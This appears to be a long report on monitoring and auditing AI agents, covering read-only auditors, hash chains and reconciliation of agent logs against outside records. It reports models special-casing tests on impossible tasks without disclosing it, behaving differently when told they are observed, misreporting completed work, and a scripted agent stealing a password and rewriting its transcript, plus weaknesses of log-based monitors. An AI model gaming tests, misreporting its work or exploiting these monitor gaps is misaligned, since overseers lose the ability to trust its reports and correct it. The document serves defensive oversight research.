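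The perfect score is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all the tasks were short, nearly all the cheating was of one plain kind, and the judge came from the same family of models as the agents. Fixed rules also made errors that are easy to overlook. An early version mistook a Python variable named "nc" for a network program of the same name. Another rule judged a test run by the exit code of the whole command line, so it counted a failed test as a pass if a later command to display a file succeeded. Ghosh found that error only by going back to read the signed records.

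### Reporting

The last step is to deliver the verdict to somebody who can act on it. The simplest way this can fail is that nobody reads the report. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents in real time, and there is no reason to expect them to be more patient with a second agent's comments on the first. Too many alerts make people even less likely to read the reports.

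A report is more useful if the reader can check it quickly. *LEDGER* (2026) argues that scores and failure labels are not enough for this, and links each claim in an agent's output to the work and evidence behind it for a person to review. Such links matter for an auditor's claims too. In Ghosh's pilot, the judge did not always quote the transcripts word for word, so an alert about the chairs should point to the stored record of the payment rather than rely on the judge's paraphrase.

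Reports should also show whether the auditor itself is working, since a lack of alerts may mean either that nothing went wrong or that the queue overflowed. Kubernetes, for example, counts the audit events it loses to export errors. The finance department could quickly read a daily line such as "4,310 events received, 4,310 judged, none dropped, longest wait 40 seconds". The company could also send the auditor a harmless test record each morning that should trigger an alert, and treat a missing alert as a fault.

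### Keeping the auditor read-only

To make the audit agent read-only, its credentials have to make interference impossible, because an instruction in its prompt not to interfere isn't enough. The company can give the auditor a bank login that shows the statement but cannot send a payment. In the log store, the recorder may add entries, the auditor may read them, and the invoice agent may do neither. Somebody should test the bank login by trying to make a one-cent payment with it and checking that the bank refuses.

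Data should flow one way, from the agent to the auditor. In Ghosh's experiments the agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with no network access. A separate program on the host computer signed a record of every tool call, and the host copied the agent's files out only after the container had stopped. The agent could not reach the host, the signing program or the hidden tests.

To show why the separation matters, Ghosh scripted an agent to read a planted password, send it out and then rewrite the transcript stored in its own workspace. A simple keyword-based judge missed the theft when it read that transcript but caught it when it read the host's copy. Because the agent was scripted, the test shows that this kind of tampering is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. In 40 runs where Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same opportunity, it never changed the transcript.

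Some designs deliberately send data both ways between the agent and its log. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent with tools for looking up its own log, including its model calls, tool use and safety gate decisions. This may help the agent work out why something failed. It also makes the log one of the agent's inputs, so anything an auditor wrote there could change what the agent does next.

Data can flow back by less obvious routes. If the auditor saves notes in a memory that the two agents share, the invoice agent may read them on its next run. If the auditor e-mails its alerts to the accounts department, and the invoice agent reads that inbox to find invoices, it will also receive the alerts about itself. The auditor therefore needs its own memory and mailbox as well as its own login. It should also have no tools that act on other systems, because some of the text it reads was written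 by strangers and can mislead a model.

Gupta's audit agents don't stop anything themselves, but their alerts can trigger a controller that pauses the monitored agent or blocks its tools. The layer that writes receipts also rejects any action that would bypass it.

### Whether observation changes the agent

Even a read-only auditor might affect the agent it observes. The recording software could slow the agent down or disturb its inputs, and an agent that learns it is being recorded could behave differently.

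Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the recording software in *Actions with Receipts*. Their receipts link each claim in an agent's answer to the source passage behind it and to the sequence of events that produced it. The agent never receives the receipts. The researchers ran tasks in pairs with the same model, prompt, tools, documents, budget and random seed, and switched the receipts on in only one run of each pair. The complete event traces were identical in 99.86 per cent of pairs and the final answers in 99.92 per cent. The task success rate was the same with and without receipts.

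The receipts probably did not cause the divergence in the remaining 0.14 per cent. When Hu and colleagues repeated runs without any receipts, the traces matched in 99.80 per cent of cases, so a few runs diverge anyway. Creating and checking a receipt took less than a millisecond per run, and storage grew by 16.9 per cent. These results are good evidence that recording does not have to disturb an agent that has no way of knowing about it.

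To test the effect of what an agent is told, Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 60 impossible tasks under several conditions, adding one sentence to its instructions in each. Without an added sentence, the model cheated on 22 of the 60.

| Sentence added to the instructions | Tasks on which it cheated, of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
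| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

The agent succeeded on 28 or 29 of the 30 ordinary versions of the tasks in every condition. Ghosh also offered the agent a second command tool, falsely described as unrecorded, to see whether it would cheat there instead. It cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks, but never with that tool. The most effective sentence doesn't mention an observer, so the drop may come less from a fear of being caught than from a reminder of what the user wants. The numbers also come from one model on one kind of task. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) likewise describes shifts in behaviour when a model's instructions mention observation, and calls them the Synthetic Hawthorne Effect after the well-known pattern in people.

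A company that runs an invoice agent welcomes such a change and can easily tell the agent that somebody reviews every payment. The same statement spoils the measurement for an evaluator who wants to know how the agent would behave unobserved, so Lu's silent monitoring hides the monitor from the agent.

Some auditors also question the agent. In Gupta's design, a suspicious action triggers a challenge, in which the system asks the agent to explain its choice and compares the answer with the receipts. This goes beyond passive observation, because the question becomes part of the agent's input, interrupts its work and reveals which action attracted attention. The challenges may still be worthwhile, since detection in Gupta's tests took 7.1 seconds longer without them.

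Ghosh's results suggest that agents disclose a good deal when asked. In their final reports, which were requested, the agents named the special case in all 55 cheats. Unprompted during the tasks, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had not mentioned it in any of their 52. The request came after the work ended and the agent no longer had any tools, so it could not affect the run. A company could question the invoice agent this way at the end of each day, though the payments would already have gone out. The answers would also be the agent's own account, so somebody would still have to compare them with the record.

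### What a hash chain proves

An auditor that reads a stored log needs a way to check that nobody has edited the log since it was written. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the invoice agent's log has three entries. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
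|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid 4,200 euros for chairs | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Paid 310 euros for paper | 7c1e | b049 |
| 3 | Paid 95 euros for a courier | b049 | 2fd8 |

Each entry's hash covers everything in the entry, including the previous entry's hash. If somebody later changes the first payment to 2,400 euros, the hash of entry 1 is no longer 7c1e, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Removing entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 refers to b049 and no remaining entry has that hash.

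The last entry has no successor to reveal a change, so somebody could alter the courier's 95 euros to 950, recompute the final hash, and leave a chain that looks intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions, and the chain alone exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last entry. A forger could also rewrite entry 1 and every hash after it, since computing a hash doesn't require a secret.

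The defence is to give somebody else a copy of the latest hash. If the company's outside accountant receives the final hash each evening (2fd8 in the example), nobody can later rewrite that day's entries without producing a hash that differs from the accountant's copy. Agent Flight Recorder automates this by combining the hashes of every 100 events into one, linking that to the previous batch's combined hash, and publishing the result on a public blockchain, where the company cannot change it. With publishing, it detected every kind of tampering tested, including a case where the operator keeps two internally consistent histories and shows them to different people. Events not yet published lack this protection. Recording added about 48 microseconds per event, and Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing costs 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events on a low-cost network.

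This shows only that an entry hasn't changed since it was written. If the money for the chairs went to a fraudster's account but the harness wrote "Paid 4,200 euros to the chair supplier", the chain would preserve that false entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that once an attacker controls the machine, their system can guarantee that nobody has altered the old entries, but not that new ones are true.

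Hu and colleagues measured a similar gap. They had people judge 384 pairs of claims and cited passages to see whether each passage supported its claim. When it did not, the receipt was still valid in about 94 per cent of cases, because the citation was intact and pointed to a real passage. The integrity check was never meant to judge the receipt's content, but a user who sees the word "verified" might easily assume that it had.

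A chain also does not protect against omission. If a harness never reports the payment for the chairs, the log shows the paper as entry 1 and the courier as entry 2, with matching hashes and no gap in the numbering. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in it. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove that the company ran an unmodified gateway, which would make bypassing it harder.

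## How an agent's log is reconciled with independent counters

To find payments missing from the harness's log, a company needs a second record kept by somebody else. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same activity in both directions and explaining every difference. Bookkeepers do this with a company's books and its bank statement, and the same method works for an agent's log.

### Why one record is not enough

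*Ring-0 by Default* points out that a coding agent writes its own transcript, whereas the operating system's kernel writes the audit trail of an ordinary program. In the paper's experiments, two of three widely used coding agents could rewrite their own transcripts when they ran with the fewest restrictions, though this doesn't show that agents do so in ordinary work. The paper lists an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent, among the most urgent protections that agents lack.

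The agent's own closing report is an even weaker record than the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such reports with the logs of the same sessions. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no push command. Other reports gave exact counts, such as 39 modified files, where the log showed only a handful of writes. So if the invoice agent ends its day by reporting "400 invoices paid", that figure is not a reliable count. Checking it against the log is worthwhile, but this tests only the model's honesty or care and can't reveal a payment that the harness never logged.

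Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that reading the log more carefully can't reveal an action that was left out of it. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, the invoice agent made only authorised payments. In the other, it made the same payments and one unauthorised payment, which the harness left out of the log. The two logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log, whether an expert auditor or a language model, must either decline to give a verdict or give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one. The proof assumes that the harness may omit actions but never invents them, and that the outside party accurately records whatever passes through it. Real harnesses can also invent entries, which is a reason to check each record against the other.

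### Which counters are independent

An independent counter is a count of an agent's actions kept by a party whose records neither the agent nor its harness can write to. If that party also records the individual events, its record is an outside ledger. Most companies already keep several counts that might qualify, though they set them up for billing or maintenance. Whether a count is independent depends on who could change it without anyone else's help.

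| Counter | What it counts | Can the harness change it? | Can the company change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's usage records | Calls to the model, and the text processed | No | No |
| Gateway's request count | Tool calls that pass through the gateway | No, if the gateway runs under a separate account | Yes, if the company runs the gateway |
| Database commits | Changes that the database has made permanent | No, if the harness has no administrator rights | Yes, if the company runs the database |
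| Kernel's process count | Programs started on one machine | No, if the harness has no administrator rights | Yes |
| Bank entries | Payments that the bank has carried out | No | No |

A company that wants to catch a faulty harness can use any of the five counters. If an outside auditor doubts the company, the auditor needs the provider's or the bank's records and should get them directly from that source, because a spreadsheet the company exports is still the company's own record.

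A separate file or a digital signature doesn't make a count independent. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the agent's runtime signs a receipt for each tool call. If the model's output reports five search results but the receipt records three, the system detects the mismatch. This is a good defence against fabrication by the model. But the runtime is part of the harness, so a harness that leaves a payment out of the log can also fail to issue a receipt for it, and the log and receipts will still agree.

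Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, evaluates such receipts by asking who holds the signing key. In Figuera's design, Sello, the service that receives a call signs a receipt with its own key and publishes it to a public log, encrypted so that only the agent's owner can read it. In the chairs example, the bank would sign, so neither the agent nor the company running it could forge the receipt. The company could forge one if a proxy it ran signed instead.

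Figuera also describes the design's limits. A service that never receives a call signs nothing, a dishonest service could collude with the company, and services currently have no incentive to issue receipts. A missing receipt is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. A counter would strengthen that evidence. If the bank numbered each customer's receipts consecutively, an owner who had receipts 211 and 213 but not 212 would know that one was missing.

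The company has to compare each independent counter with log entries for the same kind of event. The model may need four or five calls to handle one invoice, so the provider's usage records don't show how many payments the agent made. The company can compare those records with the log's count of model calls, as Dai and colleagues did with a provider's stored copies. A payment tool that runs inside the harness may not start a new process, in which case the kernel's process count wouldn't change when the agent paid for the chairs.

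### Comparing totals

Zhao recommends fixing four things before anyone reads the records to be compared: the policy to check against, the actions and period it covers, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the invoice agent, the company might choose all completed payments made with the agent's own credentials in March. If it chose later, someone could include or exclude refused payments, depending on which made the numbers agree.

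The simplest comparison uses only the two totals. It needs very little from the outside party, which can supply one number without disclosing any supplier's name. Its weakness follows from a short calculation. An omission is an event missing from the log, and a fabrication is an event in the log that never happened. Suppose that every payment has a unique identifier, that the bank's record is complete, and that *M* payments appear in both records. If *F* is the number of fabrications and *O* the number of omissions, then:

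- log total = *M* + *F*
- outside total = *M* + *O*
- log total − outside total = *F* − *O*

The log's total minus the bank's total equals the number of fabricated payments minus the number of omitted ones, so the two kinds of error can cancel. For example, if the log omits three of the bank's payments for March and includes three that never happened, both totals can be 400 even though the log has six errors.

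| | Agent log | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in both records | 397 | 397 |
| Payments only in the log | 3 | 0 |
| Payments only at the bank | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |

The log and the bank record the same number of payments, even though six entries are wrong. The totals would also match if there were no errors, or if the log included 200 fabricated payments and omitted 200 real ones. Unequal totals do show a minimum number of errors. If the log had five more payments than the bank, at least five of its entries would be fabricated.

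Some faults always produce errors in pairs that cancel out. For example, if a bug makes the harness record three new payments with an old reference number, each looks like one payment that the bank never made and another that the log never recorded. The totals will agree however often the bug occurs.

Comparing the total amount paid as well as the number of payments is an easy improvement. If the three missing payments came to 900 euros and the three invented ones to 650, the totals would differ by 250 euros and somebody would investigate. The totals would still match after the reference-number bug, because the amounts were right.

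### Matching entries by identifier

To find out which entries are wrong, the reconciler checks each identifier in the log against the bank's records, then each identifier in the bank's records against the log. In the auditing standards Zhao draws on, the first search tests occurrence, meaning that recorded events really happened, and the second tests completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. In the March example, the first search finds the three invented payments and the second finds the three missing ones, so a company that ran only one search would miss half the errors.

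The harness should generate a reference for each payment, write it to the log before sending the payment, and include it with the payment so that the bank can repeat it on the statement. If the log relies on a reference that the bank assigns only on completion, a call that times out leaves the log with no number to match against the statement. The reconciler must also check that each reference occurs only once in each record. Otherwise a harness could use one reference for two payments and log only one of them, and both bank entries would appear to be explained.

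Without a shared identifier, the reconciler can match on the account, the amount and the date. That is probably enough for a 4,200-euro purchase of chairs. It fails if the agent pays the same courier 95 euros twice on one day and logs only one payment, because the reconciler can detect that a payment is unlogged but not which one. It detects even that only if it counts the entries, since a careless search would match the single log entry to both payments.

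### Comparing content

A matching identifier shows that both records contain the payment, but the details may still differ. Suppose one of the 397 matched payments in March is for printer paper, and the log gives the amount as 310 euros while the bank paid 3,100. This is an alteration, a real event logged with the wrong content. The totals and identifiers match, so only comparing the amounts reveals it. This brings the number of wrong entries to seven.

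Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a reconciler that goes from matching to content in this way. Their agent investigates faults in computer systems and writes a structured record of each step. Three separate programs record its tool calls, its shell commands and its changes to files, and write to a directory that the agent can read but not modify. After the session, the reconciler makes three checks:

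1. Does every recorded call have a step in the agent's record, and every step a recorded call?
2. Does the name of the tool match?
3. Do the inputs match?

The third check catches an error that Vispute and Kadam report from their own deployment. The agent reported that it had searched in Montreal, but the request it had sent specified Ashburn. The agent had made the call and used the right tool, so the other two checks would have missed the error.

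Their reconciler also produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1, along with separate rates for hidden and fabricated calls. They don't yet report how well it works across different kinds of task. A single score makes a trend easy to follow, but it can hide a serious error. In the March example, 396 of the 403 distinct payments, including the three that never happened, are right in both records. That share, 98.3 per cent, would be the same whether the altered payment was wrong by one euro or by a million.

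A reconciler can compare content only if both records contain it. Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage, whether an action appears in the record at all, from fidelity, whether the record keeps enough detail to reconstruct the action. A log that notes a database query without its arguments has coverage but little fidelity, and a reconciler could match every such entry without establishing whether any of them was right. Some records, such as Figuera's receipts, hold only a hash of the content. Two hashes can be compared without revealing the data, but they differ completely if one party writes "4200" and the other "4,200.00", so both parties have to convert the data to an agreed format before hashing it.

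A third record can supply a fact that is missing from the other two. In an example that Zhao constructed for teaching, a firm requires a person to approve every e-mail that an agent sends outside the firm with an attachment. An authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a named user had approved one recipient and one attachment, identified by its hash. The agent's log shows the e-mail at 10:02:14. The mail gateway recorded its delivery at 10:02:15, to the same recipient and with a matching hash that the gateway had computed itself. The log and the gateway's record together would establish that the agent sent the e-mail, and the server's record also shows that somebody approved it first.

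For another e-mail in the same example, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's record is complete, this e-mail alone disproves the claim that a person approves every e-mail, even if the others haven't been checked yet. Confirming the claim would require checking that every e-mail in the period was captured and has an approval.

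### SAGA-MON, a reconciler that runs continuously

The comparisons so far could take place once a month. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes SAGA-MON, a reconciler that works while the system is running. It monitors a server rather than an agent. The server is part of SAGA, a system for governing agents, and it keeps a register of users and agents and decides which agents may contact each other. An agent's owner can set a policy on which other agents may contact it and how often. When the server allows a contact, it issues a one-time key that the two agents use to set up their connection.

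Laws and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over part of the server. The attacker could tell an owner that an agent had been revoked without recording the change, or let a forbidden agent through. SAGA-MON checks for such faults by comparing two records. One holds the server's incoming requests and its responses, captured by a trusted component in front of it. The other holds the changes in the server's database. Each request automatically gets a unique action identifier, which is also attached to the resulting database change.

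Both records are in order, so the program that compares them, called the verifier, can walk through the two together, keeping its place in each. It also maintains its own reconstruction of what the database should contain. For each request, it proceeds as follows:

1. If the server reported success, the verifier scans forward in the database record for a change with the same identifier. It flags any change that it has to skip on the way as injected, because no request accounts for it.
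2. If it finds no match, it waits. Once a set time has passed, it flags the request as suppressed.
3. If it finds a match, it checks the content. A new registration must equal what the user sent, an update must change only what the user asked to change, and a permitted contact must use up exactly one one-time key.
4. It checks the server's decision against the reconstructed database. A contact that the server allowed must have been permissible at that moment, and one that it refused must have broken at least one rule.
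5. It applies the change to its reconstruction and moves on to the next request.

If the verifier also has a record of the traffic between the server and the database, it can work out which of the two caused a fault.

Laws and colleagues state the conditions behind these steps as three invariants, rules that must always hold if the system is honest. *A* is the sequence of actions in the request record, and *C* is the sequence of changes in the database. *A*′ and *C*′ are the parts of *A* and *C* that fall within the waiting time. Each action *a* has an identifier id(*a*), a request req(*a*) and a response res(*a*). Δ(*a*) is the change that *a* should cause, *D* is the state of the database just before *a*, and R gives the correct response to a request in that state. The sign ∀ means "for every", and ∃! means "there is exactly one".

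| In words | In symbols | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Every action has exactly one change with its identifier, and the change is the right one | ∀*a* ∈ *A*, ∃!*c* ∈ *C*′: id(*a*) = id(*c*) and *c* = Δ(*a*) | Somebody suppressed or altered a request |
| Every change has exactly one action with its identifier | ∀*c* ∈ *C*, ∃!*a* ∈ *A*′: id(*c*) = id(*a*) | Somebody injected a change |
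| Every response is correct for the request and the state of the database | ∀*a* ∈ *A*: res(*a*) = R(*D*, req(*a*)) | The server allowed or refused something wrongly |

The first two rules define the search in both directions, and the condition *c* = Δ(*a*) defines how content is compared. As written, the first rule applies to every action, but the algorithm applies it only to requests that succeeded, because a refused request should change nothing.

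The third rule goes beyond comparing two records, and it may be the most useful one for the invoice agent. If the agent pays the chair supplier twice for one invoice, under two different references, both payments appear in the log and the bank's record with the right amounts, so the two records agree. A reconciler that also kept a list of open invoices would have crossed off the chair invoice after the first payment and would flag the second. Similarly, the opening balance plus the listed receipts minus the listed payments should equal the closing balance. If it doesn't, the bank's statement is incomplete or wrong.

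The ordered walk is efficient because the verifier reads each record only once, but it works only if both records are in the same order. A bank may complete a payment from 10:05 before one from 10:03. The verifier would then skip the 10:05 payment while looking for the 10:03 one, and wrongly flag the skipped payment as injected. A reconciler for the invoice agent should instead look up each reference in an index and report an entry only if it is still unmatched when its waiting time runs out.

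SAGA-MON does not depend on the server's code being trustworthy, but it does need a complete record of requests and responses and an accurate view of the database. Since the database exists in several copies, the verifier relies on what a majority of them contain, which works as long as an attacker controls only a minority. SAGA-MON can't detect data theft, because a server that copies its users' e-mail addresses to an outsider causes no mismatch between the records.

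To test the design, Laws and colleagues built a server that corrupted requests at random. SAGA-MON detected every attack after a brief delay. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the checks, so this shows that the algorithm works as intended but is weaker evidence about faults that nobody planned for. They also read the database through ordinary queries, although their design calls for reading the files on disk in case the database program is compromised.

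### How long to wait for the second record

The two records of a payment arrive at different times, so a reconciler that didn't wait for the second record would flag nearly every payment. The matching window is how long it waits before reporting a discrepancy. If the window is too short, the reconciler reports harmless delays, but lengthening it delays the detection of real omissions by the same amount.

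Laws and colleagues choose the window from the share of false alarms that the operator will accept. They treat the delay as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the delay follows the familiar bell curve. This is a common choice for computer networks, where most messages arrive promptly and a few take much longer. Let *μ* and *σ* be the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the delay, and let *ε* be the acceptable share of false alarms. An honest event causes a false alarm if its delay *T* exceeds the window *W*, so *W* must satisfy:

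P(*T* > *W*) = *ε*

Because ln *T* follows a bell curve, this is the same as requiring

(ln *W* − *μ*) / *σ* = *z*

where *z* is the point on the standard bell curve that a share *ε* of values exceeds. Solving for *W* gives:

*W* = exp(*μ* + *zσ*) = median delay × exp(*zσ*)

In statistical terms, the window is the 1 − *ε* quantile of the delay.

Suppose the median delay is 80 milliseconds, *σ* is 0.5, and the company accepts false alarms for 0.1 per cent of honest actions. Then *z* is about 3.09, and the window is 80 × exp(1.545), or about 375 milliseconds. Over 100,000 actions, this window produces about 100 false reports, so if real omissions are rare, nearly every report will be false.

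Waiting 0.3 seconds longer reduces the company's false reports from 100 to one per 100,000 actions. The lower rate requires a *z* of about 4.26 and a window of about 675 milliseconds. For most purposes the longer wait is clearly worthwhile, because no person could respond within those 0.3 seconds.

These figures depend on the estimate of the delay. If *σ* were 0.7 rather than 0.5, the window of 375 milliseconds would produce nearly 1,400 false reports per 100,000 actions. Laws and colleagues fitted their curves to network round-trip times between data centres and used a window of 100 milliseconds for a server and a database on opposite coasts of the United States. In an ordinary company, however, the network is often the smallest part of the delay. If the recording software sends its entries in batches every five seconds, a window of 375 milliseconds will expire before most of them arrive.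 The company should therefore measure the whole delay, from the event to the moment the reconciler can read both records.

The log-normal curve doesn't fit some delays. If a bank issues a statement each working morning, Friday evening's payments appear on Monday, and adjusting *σ* can't account for the weekend gap. A fixed deadline, such as noon on the next working day, works better. Bank entries and log entries may also need different matching windows. A harness normally writes its log entry within a second of the bank's reply, so a bank entry that still has no match in the log after a minute deserves attention, whereas a log entry may have to wait until Monday for the statement.

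The reconciler can also keep checking for the second record after it reports a discrepancy. If the record arrives late, the reconciler can withdraw the report and note the delay. This would remove most of the 100 false reports without human intervention, and the recorded delays would improve the next estimate of the window.

### Innocent causes of a discrepancy

Some differences between the log and the counters remain after any reasonable wait, even when nobody has falsified anything. The most common causes are retries, duplicate deliveries, batching and unsynchronised clocks. Each leaves a recognisable pattern, and the reconciler should look for evidence of a cause before accepting it as the explanation.

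Suppose an invoice agent sends a payment and gets no answer. *RetryBench* (2026) sets out three possibilities: the call failed before taking effect, it is still in progress, or it has finished but the result is not yet visible. The agent can't tell which of these happened by checking the account and finding no payment. If it retries, it will complete the task in the first case and pay twice in the other two.

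The usual way to prevent a retried request from being carried out twice is an idempotency key, a label that the agent's software attaches to the request. A service that supports these keys carries out a request at most once per key, however many times it arrives. The log may then show two payment attempts where the bank's records show one payment. The reconciler can rule out a fabrication by checking that both attempts have the same key, and it should count keys rather than attempts.

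*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key by hashing the agent's name, the type of action, its content and a rounded time. Rounding the time lets a quick retry produce the same key. But a retry that falls into the next time interval would get a different key, and the bank would treat it as a new payment. Storing the key and reusing it for every retry prevents this. Two genuine payments of 95 euros to the courier within one interval would get the same key unless their content differed, and the bank would carry out only one. Including the invoice number in the content gives each payment its own key.

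Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, used simulated services and a ledger of everything they did to measure how often agents repeat an action by mistake. When a request had timed out but was still in progress, leading models duplicated it in 56 per cent of runs, despite instructions to do everything exactly once. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. In 90 per cent of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The agents probably didn't know about the duplicates, so their reports would not have helped anyone find them.

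A timed-out payment should therefore have the status "unknown" in the log. Logging it as paid creates a fabrication if the bank never carried it out, and logging it as failed creates an omission if the bank completes it later. Li also proves that an agent cannot safely check and then retry unless it knows the longest time that a request can stay in progress. The same limit applies to a reconciler. In some of Li's simulations the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes, so a window covering 99.9 per cent of such delays would have to be almost two hours long. A definite answer from the bank, such as "rejected" or "expired", is better evidence than any amount of waiting.

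**Duplicate deliveries.** Sometimes the agent sends one request and the network delivers it twice. The log then shows one payment and the bank's records show two, as if the log had omitted one. If both bank entries carry the same reference, the harness probably recorded its own action correctly. Leading models produced duplicates in 74 per cent of Li's runs with this fault, since the agent receives an ordinary success message that gives no sign of the second delivery. The reconciler should not treat the mismatch as a logging error, but the company has still paid twice, so the reconciler should pass the second payment to somebody who can recover the money. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, and a company should do the same when measuring how often this happens.

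If the agent submits a batch of 20 payments as one file, the log may contain one tool call and the bank 20 entries. The bank may also list 20 separately logged payments as a single withdrawal. Comparing totals is a start, but the total could still be right if one payment is missing and another is inflated, so the reconciler needs to match the individual payments within the batch. It should also not assume that a batch either succeeds or fails as a whole. One of Li's faults interrupts a batch after the first half has taken effect, and the agent learns only that the call timed out.

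A difference between clocks can make one payment look like two errors. If the harness logs a payment at 23:59 on 31 March and the bank, whose clock is two minutes ahead, dates it 1 April, the payment looks like a fabrication in March's records and an omission in April's. Matching payments by reference across the end of the month removes both apparent errors. The matched payments also show how far apart the clocks are. If the bank's time is about two minutes later for all 397 of them, the clocks disagree, but a single payment that is three hours off needs a separate explanation.

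The reconciler shouldn't take its times from the model. *Ring-0 by Default* found that agents have no trusted clock, because the date reaches the model as text that may be wrong. The log's timestamps are more reliable, since they followed the computer's clock in the paper's tests. But software that can rewrite its log can also change the timestamps. An outside party's timestamp is better evidence when the order of events matters, such as whether an approval came before a payment.

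Other discrepancies arise because the two records cover different things. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway shows four e-mails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log, which is signed and passes its integrity check, shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Telling which happened requires more evidence, such as the gateway's record of which program sent the message. Some mismatches occur in normal operation. Dai and colleagues exempt text that a harness legitimately adds to its own record, and define each exemption by the text's position in the record, not its content. A content-based exemption would be easier to abuse, because anyone who knew the accepted wording could insert it.

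A lost record needs separate treatment. Zhao describes an e-mail with no surviving approval because the server's log for that hour disappeared when the firm moved its data. Somebody may well have approved the e-mail, so Zhao would give a verdict of "undecidable" rather than a violation or a pass. Zhao would also name the record that would have settled the matter and report its loss as a fault in itself.

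## How well reconciliation finds missing and invented entries

In principle, comparing an agent's log with an outside ledger in both directions reveals every entry that the harness left out or made up. In practice, each harness has its own format, adds text and may shorten long outputs, so even a log that nobody has falsified can differ from the ledger. *Ring-0 by Default* argues that no other defence has a reliable record to check against unless somebody keeps an independent log, so it matters how well the comparison works on real logs.

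Dai and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, *Hearsay*. It is named after the legal rule that a party cannot offer its own out-of-court statement in its favour as proof that the statement is true.

### The runs and the planted errors

The study tested five harnesses for coding agents (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on the same 14 programming tasks. Eight tasks use small new projects to recreate faults from real production incidents, such as a "dry run" option that writes data anyway. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software faults, and were chosen by a mechanical rule before any runs. No run lasted more than seven minutes.

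A different vendor's model drove the agents in each of three sets of runs:

- Claude Sonnet 5 drove the 140 primary runs, with each harness attempting every task twice.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro drove a second set of 140 runs on the same plan.
- GPT-5.5 drove a third set of 84 runs on aider, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. The researchers later added 56 runs on the other two harnesses.

Dai and colleagues then copied the logs and used a script to falsify each copy in one place, by removing an entry, inventing one, or changing the content of a real entry. The primary runs yielded 115 falsified copies (46 omissions, 41 fabrications and 28 alterations), each with its untouched original. There are fewer copies than runs because some logs had no suitable entry to change.

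A repeated timestamp or a wrong count can reveal a clumsy edit, regardless of what the entry says. To prevent this, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 5 each falsified copy beside its original and repaired the script until the model could no longer reliably pick out the falsified one. Its success rate fell from 84 to 57.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A DeepSeek model was still right 61 per cent of the time on the final copies, so some traces of the editing probably remained.

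### What sixteen frameworks record

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including the five in the experiment as well as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an audit log that the software only ever adds to, but a reader would still have to trust that software. Fourteen either kept no durable record of a session or rewrote or deleted the record in normal operation.

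Language models also did this scoring. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each framework three times, had to cite a file and line for every score, and found no framework that qualified. A DeepSeek model repeated the exercise and found none either. People re-judged 33 of the scores, but all 33 concerned other properties, such as test coverage, so the finding rests on two models' reading of the code. It also doesn't cover Claude Code, which the researchers left out because its source is not public.

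A harness can falsify its log while writing it, so that no accurate original ever exists. Dai and colleagues modified aider to do this in 28 runs. In half the runs, the harness left the model's first reply out of the log. In the other half, it invented a closing statement from the model that every test had passed. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because a chain protects whatever the harness writes, whether or not it is true.

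### Reading the log alone

Many companies would probably start by giving the log to a capable model and asking what happened. In the study, three models read the logs of the primary runs, along with two files from the benchmark: the failing test's output from before the run and a list of the final code changes. The models had to name the fault the agent was working on and say whether the agent's change had fixed it. In a separate exercise, they had to say whether somebody had altered a log.

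| Reader | Named the fault (% of runs) | Flagged falsified logs (%) | Flagged untouched logs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91 | 49 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74 | 85 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81 | 49 | 20 |
| People, by majority | not comparable | 37 | 10 |

The models were good at naming the fault when they had the logs and the two added files, but they named it in only 3 to 17 per cent of runs when they had just the final code. Scores depended on which of three grading models compared the answers with a key, and Claude's ranged from 72 to 97 per cent. The table uses the majority verdict, a rule the researchers adopted after seeing the grades.

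The readers were much worse at noticing false entries. Claude had the best balance, but it missed half of them. Gemini caught most, mainly because it flagged logs readily, whether or not they were falsified. Among the pairs with the smallest edits, it flagged 97 per cent of the falsified logs and 83 per cent of the untouched ones.

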